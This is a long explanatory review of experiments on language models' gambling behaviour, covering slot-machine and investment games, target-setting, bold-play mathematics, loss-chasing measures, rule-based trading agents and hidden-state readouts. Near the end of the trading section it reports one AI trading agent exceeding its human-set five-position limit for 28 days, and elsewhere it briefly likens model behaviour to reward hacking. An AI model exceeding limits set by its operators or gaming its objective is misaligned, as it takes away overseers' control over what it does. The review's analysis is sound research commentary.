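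Bankruptcy is also a poor guide to how much a model loses. Gemini went bankrupt more than twice as often as Claude, but Claude lost almost twice as much money on average. Gemini's problem seems to have been bet size. It often staked so much that the game ended quickly, and in 320 of its 769 bankrupt games (42%) it lost everything on a single large first bet. Claude's problem seems to have been stopping. It kept making small bets for a long time, with an expected loss of 10% on each.

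### Equal limits on the bet

Models with free stakes could bet up to $100, so they might have gone bankrupt more often simply because larger bets were available. To check this, Lee and colleagues compared games with a compulsory stake of $10, $30, $50 or $70 with games in which the model could stake anything up to the same amount. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in bankruptcy, first with the compulsory stake and then with the free one. The prompt contained all five extra statements, and each figure comes from 50 games.

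| Model | $10 | $30 | $50 | $70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0, 2 | 0, 20 | 4, 26 | 0, 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0, 12 | 2, 40 | 30, 56 | 2, 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8, 16 | 12, 66 | 66, 84 | 20, 62 |

The models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their stakes than when the stakes were fixed, even though they bet less at a time. When GPT-4o mini could stake up to $70, it bet $21 on average, but it played in every game and always bet again after its first loss. When it had to stake $70, it declined to play in 64% of games and never bet again after a first loss. The option of a smaller bet seems to have made the model more likely to start playing and to continue after losing.

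Refusing to play doesn't explain the whole difference, because Gemini played every game under both rules at the $70 limit and still went bankrupt three times as often with free stakes. It lasted 5.9 rounds and staked $282 in total with free stakes, compared with 2.9 rounds and $188 with compulsory stakes, so part of the gap comes from staking more in total. When the researchers counted only bankruptcies that occurred before a given total stake, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

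The effect depends heavily on the prompt. Without the five extra statements, two of these three models never went bankrupt under either rule at any limit, and Gemini went bankrupt slightly more often with compulsory stakes at two of the four limits. A larger test of GPT-4o mini, with 1,600 games per rule, found gaps of 11 to 18 percentage points at the limits from $30 to $70. In another experiment, with four betting rules, most of the increase also came from the freedom to change the bet every round.

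### Stated and unstated odds

Eight of the 32 prompts give both the payout and the win rate, eight give neither, and 16 give one of the two. When a prompt gives both, multiplying them is enough to show that the model will lose money on average.

Giving the models both numbers did not make them stop. With free stakes, GPT-4o mini went bankrupt in 25% of games when the prompt gave both numbers and 20% when it gave one or neither. The rates were 32% and 17% for Claude, 7.5% and 4.8% for Gemma, and 79% and 70% for Llama.

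Lee and colleagues attribute these increases to longer prompts. Across the four models, the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with none of the extra statements to 59% with all five. They therefore compared prompts with the same number of statements, and found that the bankruptcy rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the prompt included both numbers.

That comparison is unfair. A two-statement prompt that gives both numbers can't include any other instruction, whereas seven of the nine other pairs tell the model to set a target or maximise its reward, and both of these instructions increase betting. The simpler comparison avoids this problem because every combination of the other three statements appears equally often with and without the numbers. Giving both numbers therefore seems to have increased bankruptcy by 3 to 16 points. The two numbers may have opposite effects. In the 2025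 version, mentioning the threefold prize made the four commercial models take more risk on average, and mentioning the win rate made them slightly more careful.

Models that did not receive the numbers could hardly have learned them from the game. With a threefold payout, a player breaks even at a win rate of 33.3%, only 3.3 points above the true rate. Claude and Llama played about 28 rounds on average, and a player who makes 28 equal bets has a 32% chance of at least breaking even. Even after 190 rounds, the typical error in an estimate of the win rate is as large as the 3.3-point difference. Without the numbers, a model can know that it should stop only from its general knowledge of casinos, so its bets may reflect a lack of information. This does not explain the bets of a model that has read both numbers.

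In another experiment, some prompts also stated that the game has a negative expected value and that stopping immediately maximises it. When the models could choose stakes up to $70, bankruptcy fell with this statement from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to 0% for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for Llama. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the statement. Gemini and Gemma could clearly stop when told the answer, although a model may also read such a statement as advice to stop.

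Showing the models an example of someone else's game made less difference. Of the three commercial models in this test, only Gemini responded clearly, and only when it could choose its bet size. It went bankrupt in 21% of games after a cautious example and in 52% after one with rising bets. Both examples overstated the balance after a win, but the error was larger in the one with rising bets, which may have made raising bets look more profitable than it was.

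### Targets that models set for themselves

Telling a model to set a target has one of the strongest effects on betting. In a test of single slot-machine decisions, Gemma stopped 64% of the time without this instruction and 6% with it. Its average bet rose from 5% to 22% of its balance.

Lee and colleagues studied targets more closely in an investment game of up to 100 rounds. In each round, the model could choose one of three gambles, with a high, medium or low chance of winning, or take its money back and end the game. They varied the maximum stake, whether the model could bet less than that, and whether the prompt told it to set a target, maximise its reward, do both or do neither. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in bankruptcy. Each figure is based on 800 games.

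| Model | No target | Own target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.6 | 10.9 |

The average over the six models rose from 19% to 36%. Nearly all of the increase came from the four commercial models, while Gemma, which had shown a strong effect on the slot machine, showed none here. The freedom to choose the stake mattered less than on the slot machine and mostly made games longer. The size of the permitted stake mattered more, and bankruptcy with compulsory stakes rose from 5.8% at $10 to 46.5% at $70.

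A target can keep a player in a losing game because it gives a reason to continue at any balance below it. In one game, Claude had $66 left and wanted at least $100, so it reasoned that it still needed to gain $34. Reaching a target should at least be a reason to stop, but the models often raised theirs during play. By a strict count of explicitly stated targets, the commercial models did this in about a third of the games with this instruction, and the open-weight models in about a quarter to a third.

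### When large bets make sense

Lee and colleagues describe the models' betting as irrational. That description fits a model whose goal is to make as much money as possible under known odds, but it fits less well when the prompt includes an instruction to choose a target and make decisions accordingly. A player who must turn $100 into $200 can't do it by stopping, and the best way to try is to bet a lot at once.

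In the 1960s, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that bold play is the best strategy for reaching a fixed target in losing games of this kind. A bold player stakes just enough to reach the target with a single win, or the whole balance if that isn't enough. On this machine, a bold player with $100 and a target of $200 first stakes $50, because a win would add $100. That bet wins 30% of the time. After a loss, the player stakes the remaining $50, and a win raises the balance to $150. From there, bold play reaches $200 about 70% of the time. The total chance of success is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.70, or about 45%.

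A player who makes $10 bets until the balance reaches $200 or runs out succeeds only about 26% of the time. Small bets do worse, even though they feel safer, because they take many more rounds and the machine takes a share of each bet. This player bets an average total of about $480, compared with about $106 for the bold player.

A player who starts a losing game with $100 can't have an expected final balance above $100, so no betting strategy gives more than a 50% chance of ending with $200. A player who refuses to stop before doubling the money will therefore go bankrupt at least half the time. The high bankruptcy rates in games with targets are partly a result of the instruction to reach the target.

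The investment game shows the same effect with risk instead of bet size. If every bet is $10 and there is no limit on rounds, always choosing the gamble with a 10% chance of nine times the stake doubles $100 about 37% of the time. Always choosing the one with a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake does so about 7% of the time. A player with a target should therefore prefer the riskiest gamble, even if it doesn't like risk for its own sake. Telling the models to set a target raised the share of their choices that went to this gamble by 11 percentage points on average.

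The individual results are harder to interpret. Many GPT replies broke off before stating a decision, so the figures for those models are unreliable. Gemini chose the riskiest gamble 88% of the time even without a target, but this may not reflect a strong taste for risk, because the three gambles are documented as having equal average returns only in the runs with open-weight models.

In the 2025 version, Lee and colleagues defined an "irrationality index" as the weighted sum of the average bet-to-balance ratio (weight 0.4), the share of losses followed by a larger bet (0.3), and the share of bets that risk at least half the balance (0.3). A bold player who starts with $100 and loses $50 twice has bet-to-balance ratios of 0.5 and 1, never raises the bet, and risks at least half the balance both times. The index is then 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.60, while the highest average for any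 of the four models was 0.27. By this measure, bold play is more irrational than the models' typical play, even though it is the best possible way to pursue a target. The index also rises and falls with the bankruptcy rate across prompts, partly because betting half the balance at a time is a quick way to lose it.

Bold play only partly justifies how the models bet. Claude's long series of small bets is a bad way to reach a target. Raising the target after reaching it is also self-defeating, because each increase lowers the chance of success. Even bold play turns $100 into $400 only 21% of the time. If a model is told to maximise its reward but isn't given a target, it has little reason to bet at all once it knows the odds.

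### Rich and poor players

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) gave GPT-4.1 three identities. The rich player had $10,000 and was told to preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk. The middle-income player had $500 and aimed for steady growth. The poor player had $50 and was told to take calculated risks to improve its situation. Each played 50 sessions of up to 50 rounds on each of three slot machines, where a win paid twice the stake. One machine paid 50% of the time and another 35%. The third started at 40% and became more likely to pay after each consecutive loss. The model was not given these odds.

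The rich player lasted 1.1 rounds on average, the middle-income player 7.8 and the poor player 37.4. The counts of rounds and bets imply that the rich player placed about 16 bets in 150 sessions. The poor player chose to stop in about five of its 150 sessions, so nearly all the others must have ended at the round limit or when the money ran out. Its average bet was $6.74, or 13.5% of its starting balance, compared with 4.5% for the middle-income player.

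Dubedy interprets these differences as evidence for prospect theory, in which people seek risk when facing losses. A simpler explanation is that the model followed its instructions, since one prompt told it to avoid risk and another told it to take risks. The experiment changed the instruction and the balance together, so it can't isolate the effect of poverty. Dubedy acknowledges that the model may have been acting out a stereotype.

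The model also rated the risk in every round from 0 to 100. The poor player's rating settled at about 65 within five rounds and then hardly moved. Over all its sessions, the correlation between the round number and the rating was only 0.03. Dubedy concludes that the model barely updates its beliefs in response to outcomes.

The model's fairness ratings also suggest that it learns slowly. On average, it rated the 50% machine 60 out of 100 and the 35% machine 54, even though a player loses an average of 30 cents per dollar staked on the 35% machine. In 93% of the rounds on that machine, the model said it was unsure whether the machine was fair. Fifty rounds should be enough to notice the problem in most sessions, since a 35% machine has only about a 2% chance of paying out in 25 or more of them.

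The flat risk ratings are weaker evidence because a risk rating is not an estimate of the win rate, and a player with $50 may be in danger on any machine. Averages can also hide learning: if good luck lowers the rating in some sessions and bad luck raises it in others, the average may stay the same. A better test would be to compare the ratings in each session with that session's wins and losses, or to ask the model for the chance of winning.

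The model rated its uncertainty higher and its expected rewards lower before it stopped than before it played on. But almost all the decisions to stop came when it played as a rich or middle-income person, while 84% of the bets came when it played as a poor one. The difference in ratings may therefore reflect the three identities more than what makes a player stop.

### The balloon task

Refusing every bet is the best strategy on a slot machine that loses the player money on average. A model that was equally cautious in the balloon task would do poorly, because the first pumps are nearly always worth the risk.

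A model can fail by stopping too soon or too late, so it has to learn roughly how strong each kind of balloon is. In *CogBench*, the best number of pumps is 4 for the weakest kind and 64 for the strongest.

The benchmark tested 35 models on this task in 2024. The main analysis compares seven well-known models, all of which had difficulty with the task. They either never took a risk or always risked everything. A base version of Llama 2 and its chat version had the same score but opposite behaviour. This is possible because a player earns nothing either by never pumping or by pumping until every balloon bursts. A player who knew the odds and used the best plan for each of the three kinds of balloon would earn 420 points on average in the 30-balloon game.

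The format may have contributed to these extremes. Models had to answer 0 to inflate the balloon or 1 to skip, and the researchers set the temperature to zero, so each model always gave its most probable answer. A habit of favoring one digit would therefore look like recklessness or extreme caution. *CogBench* also found that open-source models took less risk than commercial ones after accounting for other differences. When most models are at one extreme or the other, that average difference is weak evidence of how they weigh the risk of a burst against the chance of another point.

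*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a newer version of the balloon task, asking four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to choose a number of pumps in advance. It calculated the result from the probability of each possible answer instead of recording a single reply, which can reveal intermediate attitudes to risk. This version does not test learning, because the model never sees a balloon burst and changes its plan. No one appears to have published a balloon experiment with feedback on a recent large model.

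### Addiction as a description

The 2025 version of the slot-machine experiment attracted wide press coverage. The models lost control much less often than Ynetnews suggested in *Top AI models show signs of real gambling addiction*, which said that models in a virtual casino "lose control—just like people do". When they had to bet $10 at a time, they nearly always left with money. When they could choose their bet size, two of the six models went bankrupt in only 5% to 6% of games.

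Gambling disorder is a lasting problem that causes distress or damages a person's life. Its symptoms include needing larger bets for the same excitement, becoming restless when trying to stop, and lying about gambling. Most of these have no equivalent when a language model plays a slot-machine game. Each game starts from a new prompt, so the model has no memory of earlier games that could make it want to play again. The experiments also do not measure distress or craving.

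Lee and colleagues make a narrower claim in the NeurIPS version. In the conclusion, they write of "gambling-like irrationality" and argue that the behaviour resembles some of the clinical criteria, citing larger bets relative to the balance after losses, rising targets, and statements about winning money back. They found these statements by keyword search and note that no human readers have validated the search rules. They also compare the behaviour to known AI problems such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. This comparison may be more useful than the one to addiction because it directs attention to the instructions and the objective, which strongly affected the results.

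All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with a model released this year. Bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72% between models under the same rules, so the results can't be used to predict how a current model would behave. A rerun would be easy and should include prompts without a target and prompts that state both the payout and the win rate.

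Newer evidence from poker suggests that many models do respond to the cost of playing. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models played fewer hands and raised less often at the start of a hand when the price of entering each hand increased, though the size and form of the change varied. Similarly, GPT-4o mini declined most of the slot-machine games with a compulsory $70 bet. Unlike the slot machine, however, poker allows a skilled player to make money by staying in the game.

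## Loss chasing

Psychologists use "loss chasing" for both raising the next bet after a loss and playing on in the hope of winning the money back. A gambler can do one without the other. In the slot-machine game of Lee and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept making small bets while its balance shrank, possibly to recover its losses. When Gemini 2.5 Flash bet its whole balance on the first spin, it can't have been chasing losses, because it had not lost yet.

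### What gamblers do

The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, describes a gambler who "often returns another day to get even". Records from online casinos suggest that the average gambler does not behave like this. Zhang, Rights and colleagues (2024), in *Between-session chasing of losses and wins in an online eCasino*, analysed 1.9 million visits by 15,544 people in Canada. Slot-machine players took 8.6% longer to come back after losing one standard deviation more than usual, and came back 6.7% sooner after winning one standard deviation more than usual. Only roulette players returned sooner after larger losses. Gamblers differed widely, so some may chase losses even though the average gambler doesn't.

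A language model starts every game from a new prompt, so it can only chase losses within a game. *Winning and losing in online gambling* (Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest human comparison, using 10.4 million rounds of an online dice game. Frequent gamblers were 1.24 times as likely as their own average to end a session after a loss, and only 0.17 times as likely after a win. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a player who runs out of money has always just lost. Players changed their stake after fewer than 2% of rounds, and on average they raised it very slightly after wins but not after losses. The only sign of loss chasing was that players made their first move in a new round faster after losing.

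Laboratory studies have produced conflicting results on whether people bet more after a loss. One reason may be what the economist Alex Imas described as the realization effect. People tend to bet more while a loss is only on paper, and less once it is realized, meaning the money has changed hands. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested language models for this effect by describing an earlier gain or loss in the prompt and asking for a slot-machine wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The models wagered more after larger realized losses than after a small one, whereas people tend to become more cautious once a loss is realized. But the models only read about these losses and did not play the game that caused them.

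### The loss-chasing index

Lee and colleagues measure chasing by the change in the bet-to-balance ratio after a loss. Let *r*ₜ be the ratio in round *t*, and let *L* be the set of losing rounds after which the model bet again. The index is

(1/|*L*|) × Σ max(0, (*r*ₜ₊₁ − *r*ₜ)/*r*ₜ)

where the sum runs over the rounds in *L*, and |*L*| is the number of those rounds. In words, the index is the average relative rise in the ratio after a loss, with every fall counted as zero.

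Suppose a player with $100 bets $10 and loses. The same $10 is now 11.1% of the remaining $90 instead of 10% of $100, a relative rise of 11.1%. If the player instead bets $30 and loses, another $30 is 42.9% of the remaining $70, a relative rise of 42.9%. A player who loses a share *r* of the balance and repeats the bet scores *r*/(1 − *r*) on the index. The index therefore rises even when the player doesn't choose to bet more, and it rises more for larger bets.

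The ratio of bet to balance can rise even when the player bets less. A player who bets $50 out of $100, loses, and then bets $30 has cut the stake by 40%, but the ratio has risen from 50% to 60%. To score zero after a loss, a player has to cut the stake at least in proportion to the balance.

A sample prompt in the paper shows a longer losing run. The player starts with $120 and loses bets of $15, $20, $15 and $15, or 12.5%, 19.0%, 17.6% and 21.4% of the balance at the time. The ratio of bet to balance rises by 52%, falls, and then rises by 21%, so the index is (0.52 + 0 + 0.21)/3, or about 0.25. In dollars, the player raises the bet once, from $15 to $20, and returns to $15 in the next round.

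Counting falls as zero also makes random variation look like chasing. Suppose a player flips a coin before each round to decide whether to bet 5% or 15% of the balance. The ratio triples a quarter of the time, a rise of 200%, and otherwise the score is zero. The index averages 50%, even though the player ignores wins and losses.

### Reading the 58% figure

After a single loss, the ratio rose by 58% on average when models could choose their stakes and by 10% when they had to bet $10. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can rise mechanically, without a larger bet, and describe the index as a measure of exposure to risk after a loss. The 10% rise must be entirely mechanical, because these models could not change their bets, and it is about what the formula gives for a $10 bet from a balance near $100.

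Models with free stakes bet a larger share of their balance, so their mechanical rise is larger too. Their average ratio was 19 percentage points higher than with compulsory $10 bets, which puts it at roughly 30%. At that ratio, repeating a lost bet raises the ratio by about 43%. This estimate is rough because the average covers all rounds, not only lost rounds that were followed by another bet. It still suggests that much of the 58% does not reflect a decision to bet more.

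After a single win, the ratio rose by 28% with free stakes. This is surprising because a win increases the balance, which would lower the ratio if the stake stayed the same. The table shows the next bet that would produce the reported averages for a player who starts with $100.

| First bet | Rise if the player repeats a lost bet | Next bet for a 58% rise after a loss | Next bet for a 28% rise after a win |
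|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 11.1% | $14.22 | $15.36 |
| $30 | 42.9% | $33.18 | $61.44 |

The reported rise after a win works out to more dollars than the rise after a loss, and for the $30 bet the difference is large. Random variation in stakes could inflate both averages, so these amounts do not describe a typical game. They are still a reason to take chasing after wins as seriously as chasing after losses. Lee and colleagues also found that some of the commercial models raised their bets mainly after wins, while others kept playing regardless of the outcome.

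The best check for loss chasing would be the change in the dollar stake after each loss. Lee and colleagues report average dollar stakes for whole games, but not this change. In *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2022) measured loss chasing in human gamblers without using the balance, by correlating the size of each wager with its position in the session. A player who always bets $10 shows no trend on this measure.

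Lee and colleagues calculated a similar correlation for Llama-3.1-8B, but used the bet-to-balance ratio instead of the wager. The correlation averaged 0.44 when the model could choose its stakes and 0.11 when every bet had to be $10. The ratio's rise in the fixed-bet games is another sign of the mechanical effect, but the much higher correlation with free stakes shows that the two kinds of game developed differently.

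### Playing on after a loss

The evidence is better for the other form of chasing, betting again after a loss. GPT-4o mini bet again after its first loss in 68% of games when it had to bet $10 and in 81% when it could choose its stake. The share also rose from 82% to 98% for Gemma-2-9B and from 89% to almost 100% for Claude. It hardly changed for Llama, which nearly always continued under either rule. Only Gemini continued less often when it could choose its stake (69%, against 92% with fixed bets), partly because a large first bet often left it with nothing.

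Lee and colleagues had Llama play under four sets of rules, each giving it one more choice than the last, to find out which choice keeps a model playing. The table shows the results. Games without a bet count as zero rounds.

| Rule | Bankrupt (%) | Games with a bet (%) | Average bet | Bet again after first loss (%) | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory $70 bet | 2 | 61 | $67.80 | 18 | 1.0 |
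| Llama picks one stake up to $70 and keeps it | 5 | 87 | $36.60 | 45 | 1.9 |
| Llama picks a new stake up to $70 every round | 85 | 97 | $30.90 | 100 | 15.9 |
| Llama picks a new stake up to $100 every round | 80 | 96 | $31.10 | 100 | 15.1 |

Llama's bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when it could change its bet between rounds. Letting it choose a stake only once made little difference, and neither did raising the limit to $100. Lee and colleagues conclude that being able to change bets matters because the model can then choose a new stake after a loss, which is when loss chasing happens.

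These results are much clearer evidence that Llama chased losses by continuing to play than that it did so by raising its bets. Its average bet was lowest under the two rules with the most bankruptcies, and it lost its money because it kept betting. Multiplying the average bet by the average number of rounds gives about $70 staked per game under the first two rules and between $470 and $490 under the others.

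As with GPT-4o mini, Llama may have kept playing because it could bet less. If it loses a $37 bet and can't change the stake, it has to risk another $37 of its remaining $63 to continue, whereas with a variable stake it can risk less. The experiment let Llama both raise and lower its bet, so the results can't show which option mattered. Testing one rule that allows only lower bets and another that allows only higher ones could separate their effects.

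A related experiment with Llama and Gemma compared bets fixed at $70 with bets of any size up to $70. Each model played 100 games under each rule. Letting the models choose their bet size raised the bankruptcy rate from 6% to 82% for Llama and from 1% to 15% for Gemma. However, under the fixed-bet rule, Llama placed no bet in 44 games and Gemma placed none in 79, so those games can't show how either model responds to a loss.

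Leaving those games out hardly changes the conclusion for Llama. Six of the 56 games with a bet ended in bankruptcy (11%), still far below 82%. For Gemma, the comparison becomes one bankruptcy in 21 games (5%) against 15%, a difference that could easily be chance. The four-rule result also holds after this correction. Llama went bankrupt in about 3% of the games it played under the compulsory rule and 88% of those it played when it could pick a new stake up to $70. The strong evidence therefore comes only from Llama, a small model released in 2024.

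### What models write about their losses

Models in these games often explain their decisions, and some of the explanations sound like those of problem gamblers. After a loss left it with $70 in the investment game, GPT-4o mini wrote of "the need to recover from the previous loss" and set a target of $100. Lee and colleagues searched the models' explanations from the slot-machine game for 23 expressions in four groups. The loss-chasing group includes "recover", "win back" and "regain", and the pattern group includes "trend" and "hidden".

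Five of the six models used loss-chasing language more often when they could choose their stakes. The share of decisions just after a loss that contained such language was 5 to 18 percentage points higher than with compulsory bets. Telling models to set a target raised this share in four models. With that instruction, the number of uses per game rose in all six, but longer games also give a model more chances to use such language.

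Pattern language changed less consistently. With free stakes, it was 1 to 8 points more common in four models, but 2 points less common in Gemini and 6 points less in Llama. More talk about patterns therefore can't explain why free stakes were so harmful to Llama, which went bankrupt more often than any other model in the main experiment. Language suggesting that earlier spins had changed the odds also increased in some models and decreased in others.

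A keyword search cannot distinguish between a model accepting an idea and rejecting it. GPT-4.1 mini once mentioned the temptation to raise its bet "to recover losses faster", then warned that doing so could use up its funds. Lee and colleagues list this as an example of loss-recovery language, although it is an argument against chasing. Another search expression matches "machine" followed closely by "hot", "cold" or "due", so it would also match "leave the machine due to the poor odds".

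As a check, the researchers wrote a second list of 30 expressions based on questionnaires about gambling beliefs. With this list, the instruction to set a target also increased gambling-related language in every model. The increase was 45 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and 4 for Llama. When the researchers removed expressions that a model could have picked up from the instruction, the increases were still 42 and 3 points, so the models were not just repeating the instruction's wording.

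### The gambler's fallacy and the hot-hand fallacy

Some of these explanations could come from two mistaken beliefs about streaks. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a streak of one outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely, even when the rounds are independent. The hot-hand fallacy is the belief that a streak is likely to continue when it isn't. The name comes from basketball fans, who expect a player who has just scored to score again. Researchers still disagree about whether the fans are wrong, as *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) explains. On the slot machine, streaks don't affect the next spin, because every spin has the same 30% chance of winning.

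People show the gambler's fallacy in casinos and in the laboratory. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) cites security footage of roulette players who bet more on a colour after a long run of the other. The fallacy is stronger in people who see the outcomes one at a time than in people who see the whole sequence at once. It can also lead to a belief in hot streaks. A player who expects luck to reverse quickly will find a long run of wins hard to explain, and may decide that the machine is "hot".

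Language models share part of this bias when they make up random sequences. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Gemma switched between heads and tails even more than people do, while GPT-3.5 showed no consistent tendency. Models can also show the opposite tendency. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports that after seeing enough repetitions of a pattern of coin flips, GPT-3.5 models changed abruptly from producing random-looking flips to continuing the pattern. Neither experiment involved betting. In Horowitz and Plonsky's lotteries, where choices had payoffs, models usually picked whichever option had just paid more, as if they expected it to keep doing so.

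After a run of losses on the slot machine, a player who commits the gambler's fallacy has a reason to bet more, because a win seems due, while one who commits the hot-hand fallacy has a reason to leave, because the machine seems cold. In one game, Claude wrote that four consecutive losses suggested "a potential cold streak", which would be a reason to stop. Any four spins on this machine have a 24% chance of all losing, so such a run is not unusual. The sample prompt also includes a line that counts consecutive losses, so a model that mentions a streak may only be repeating the prompt.

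### Whether the stated reasons cause the bets

A model's explanation could affect its bet. In the investment game, the model is prompted to give its reasoning before its decision, so anything it writes about recovering losses is part of its input when it chooses an amount. But a loss or an instruction could also produce the explanation and the bet separately, in which case the explanation would be a sign of loss chasing but not its cause.

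The experiments by Lee and colleagues do not separate these possibilities. Researchers could test them by stopping a model just before it names its bet, replacing a sentence about recovering losses with one saying that the odds have not changed, and letting it finish. If the bets stayed the same, the sentence probably had little influence. The link between reasoning and choice may be weak, since Gemma 2 often worked out the right choice in Schmied and colleagues' bandit games and then pressed a different button.

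The instruction to set a target makes the explanations harder to interpret. If a model has set a target of $100 and has $70 left, an explanation that mentions winning back $30 correctly describes its task. Bold play, the best way to reach a target on this machine, can also look like chasing. A bold player who bets $50 out of $100, loses, and bets the remaining $50 scores 100% on the index without raising the bet or committing a fallacy.

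### Trading agents with fixed rules

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, October 2026) found no increase in risk after losses. The study examined 2,627 trades, mostly in cryptocurrencies, that four AI agents made over six and a half months. All the authors work for Hygentra, the company that runs the agents.

Each trade had a stop, a price at which the software automatically closes a losing position. A stop 1% from the opening price limits the planned loss to 1% of the position. The researchers compared the median stop distance after wins with the median after losses. They also compared the share of each agent's trades that followed a loss with its overall loss rate. They expected the two to match if losses did not affect how often the agent traded.

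| Agent's strategy | Stop after a win (%) | Stop after one loss (%) | Stop after two losses (%) | Trades that followed a loss (%) | Overall loss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Trend following | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Breakout | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 57.0 | 57.3 |
| Momentum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 57.4 | 57.5 |

No agent widened its stop-loss after losing, and the breakout agent tightened it. The agents could look up the results of past trades and were prompted to use that record, so they were not simply unaware of their losses.

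The test of trading frequency is much weaker than it appears. If an agent holds one position at a time, every trade after the first follows exactly one earlier trade, so the share of trades that follow a loss will almost exactly match the loss rate, however long the agent waits between trades. These agents could hold several positions at once, so the test has some ability to detect a change, but it still ignores the time between trades. Comparing waiting times after wins and losses would be more informative, because the gamblers studied by Chen and colleagues chased losses only in their speed of play.

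The test of risk also leaves out position size, the closest equivalent of a bet. Doubling a $1,000 position with a 1% stop raises the amount at risk from $10 to $20, so an agent could double its stake after every loss without changing its stop. The study can't rule this out because position size is missing for about 89% of the trades.

Even if the agents did not chase losses at all, differences in design could explain the contrast with the slot machine. Humans wrote the trading rules, including the settings for stops and profit targets and a limit of five open positions, and separate software carried out the trades. The models on the slot machine could choose any stake they could afford and had no rule about when to stop. The trading agents are in this way similar to the models that had to bet $10, which rarely went bankrupt. The rules did not always prevent excessive risk, since one agent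 exceeded the five-position limit for 28 days.

The measures differ as well. A stop is a percentage of the price, so it stays the same when an agent's balance falls, whereas an unchanged bet on the slot machine becomes a larger share of the balance. Continuing after a loss is a mistake on a machine that is known to lose money on average, but it can be reasonable in a market, because a trading strategy can be profitable even if it loses on many trades. Also, about 82% of the trades were simulated.

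Automatic rules may also explain why all four agents typically held winning positions longer than losing ones. For the momentum agent, the typical times were 4.6 and 2.2 hours. Human investors tend to do the reverse, selling winners early and holding losers in the hope of a recovery, which economists call the disposition effect. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found this effect in AI agents trading in an experimental market, even though the asset's true value was constant and public. Hygentra's agents had automatic stops that closed many losing positions for them, so the shorter holding times for losing positions do not show that the models were willing to accept a loss. Running the same agents with and without these stops, and recording the size of every position, would show how much of the restraint comes from the models.

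## Internal activity and bet size

The reasons a model writes down may have little to do with what produced its bet. Researchers who have the model's weights can also record the numbers it computes before it answers and change them to see whether the bet changes.

### Hidden states, readouts and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token, and the next layer takes these hidden states as input. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42. Each hidden state in these models contains several thousand numbers.

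Each of these numbers rarely corresponds to a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might be active for text about cooking and another for computer code.

A linear readout predicts a value, such as the next bet, by multiplying each number or feature by a weight and adding the results. The weights define a direction, and moving the hidden state in that direction raises the prediction. A readout shows that the hidden state contains information about the bet. Steering adds a direction to the hidden state while the model is running, which tests whether changing the hidden state changes the bet.

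### Predicting bets

Lee and colleagues recorded hidden states of Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B just before each decision in the slot machine, the investment game and a third game called the "mystery wheel". The wheel returns the same 90 cents per dollar and takes bets of $1 to $30, and its prompts never include the odds.

A shrinking balance raises the bet-to-balance ratio even if the bet stays the same, so a readout that tracked only the balance could seem to predict risk-taking. The researchers therefore predicted each betting measure from the balance and round number alone, and subtracted that prediction. They picked the 200 features that correlated best with the remainder, fitted a readout to them, and tested it on games they had kept out of all these steps. Keeping those games out matters because, in one case, using them in the balance correction raised the readout's score from 0.29 to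 0.78.

The score is R², the share of the variation that the readout predicts. A readout that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Model | Game | Bet-to-balance ratio | Loss-chasing index | Bets of at least half the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Slot machine | 0.167 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| Gemma | Investment | 0.203 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Gemma | Wheel | 0.072 | 0.107 | −0.022 |
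| LLaMA | Slot machine | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.036 |
| LLaMA | Investment | 0.268 | 0.021 | 0.307 |
| LLaMA | Wheel | 0.070 | 0.145 | 0.027 |

Most of these values are reliably above chance, but they are small. With an R² of 0.167, the typical prediction error falls by only 9%. The high values for LLaMA in the investment game may partly reflect something other than bet size, because 35% of the decisions counted there were to leave the game. The slot-machine figures include only bets.

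Much of this information is also in the record of the game. For Gemma on the slot machine, the ordinary game record gave an R² of 0.140, the features gave 0.167, and the two together gave 0.205. Adding the features to a more detailed record of 65 variables raised R² by 0.044 under one way of splitting the data and 0.002 under another.

A readout of Gemma's internal activity predicted its slot-machine bets more accurately when the prompt told the model to set a target (0.153, against 0.063 without the instruction). Lee and colleagues conclude that a goal makes the internal signal of risk easier to read. But the instruction also makes Gemma bet more and probably vary its bets more, which gives the readout more variation to predict.

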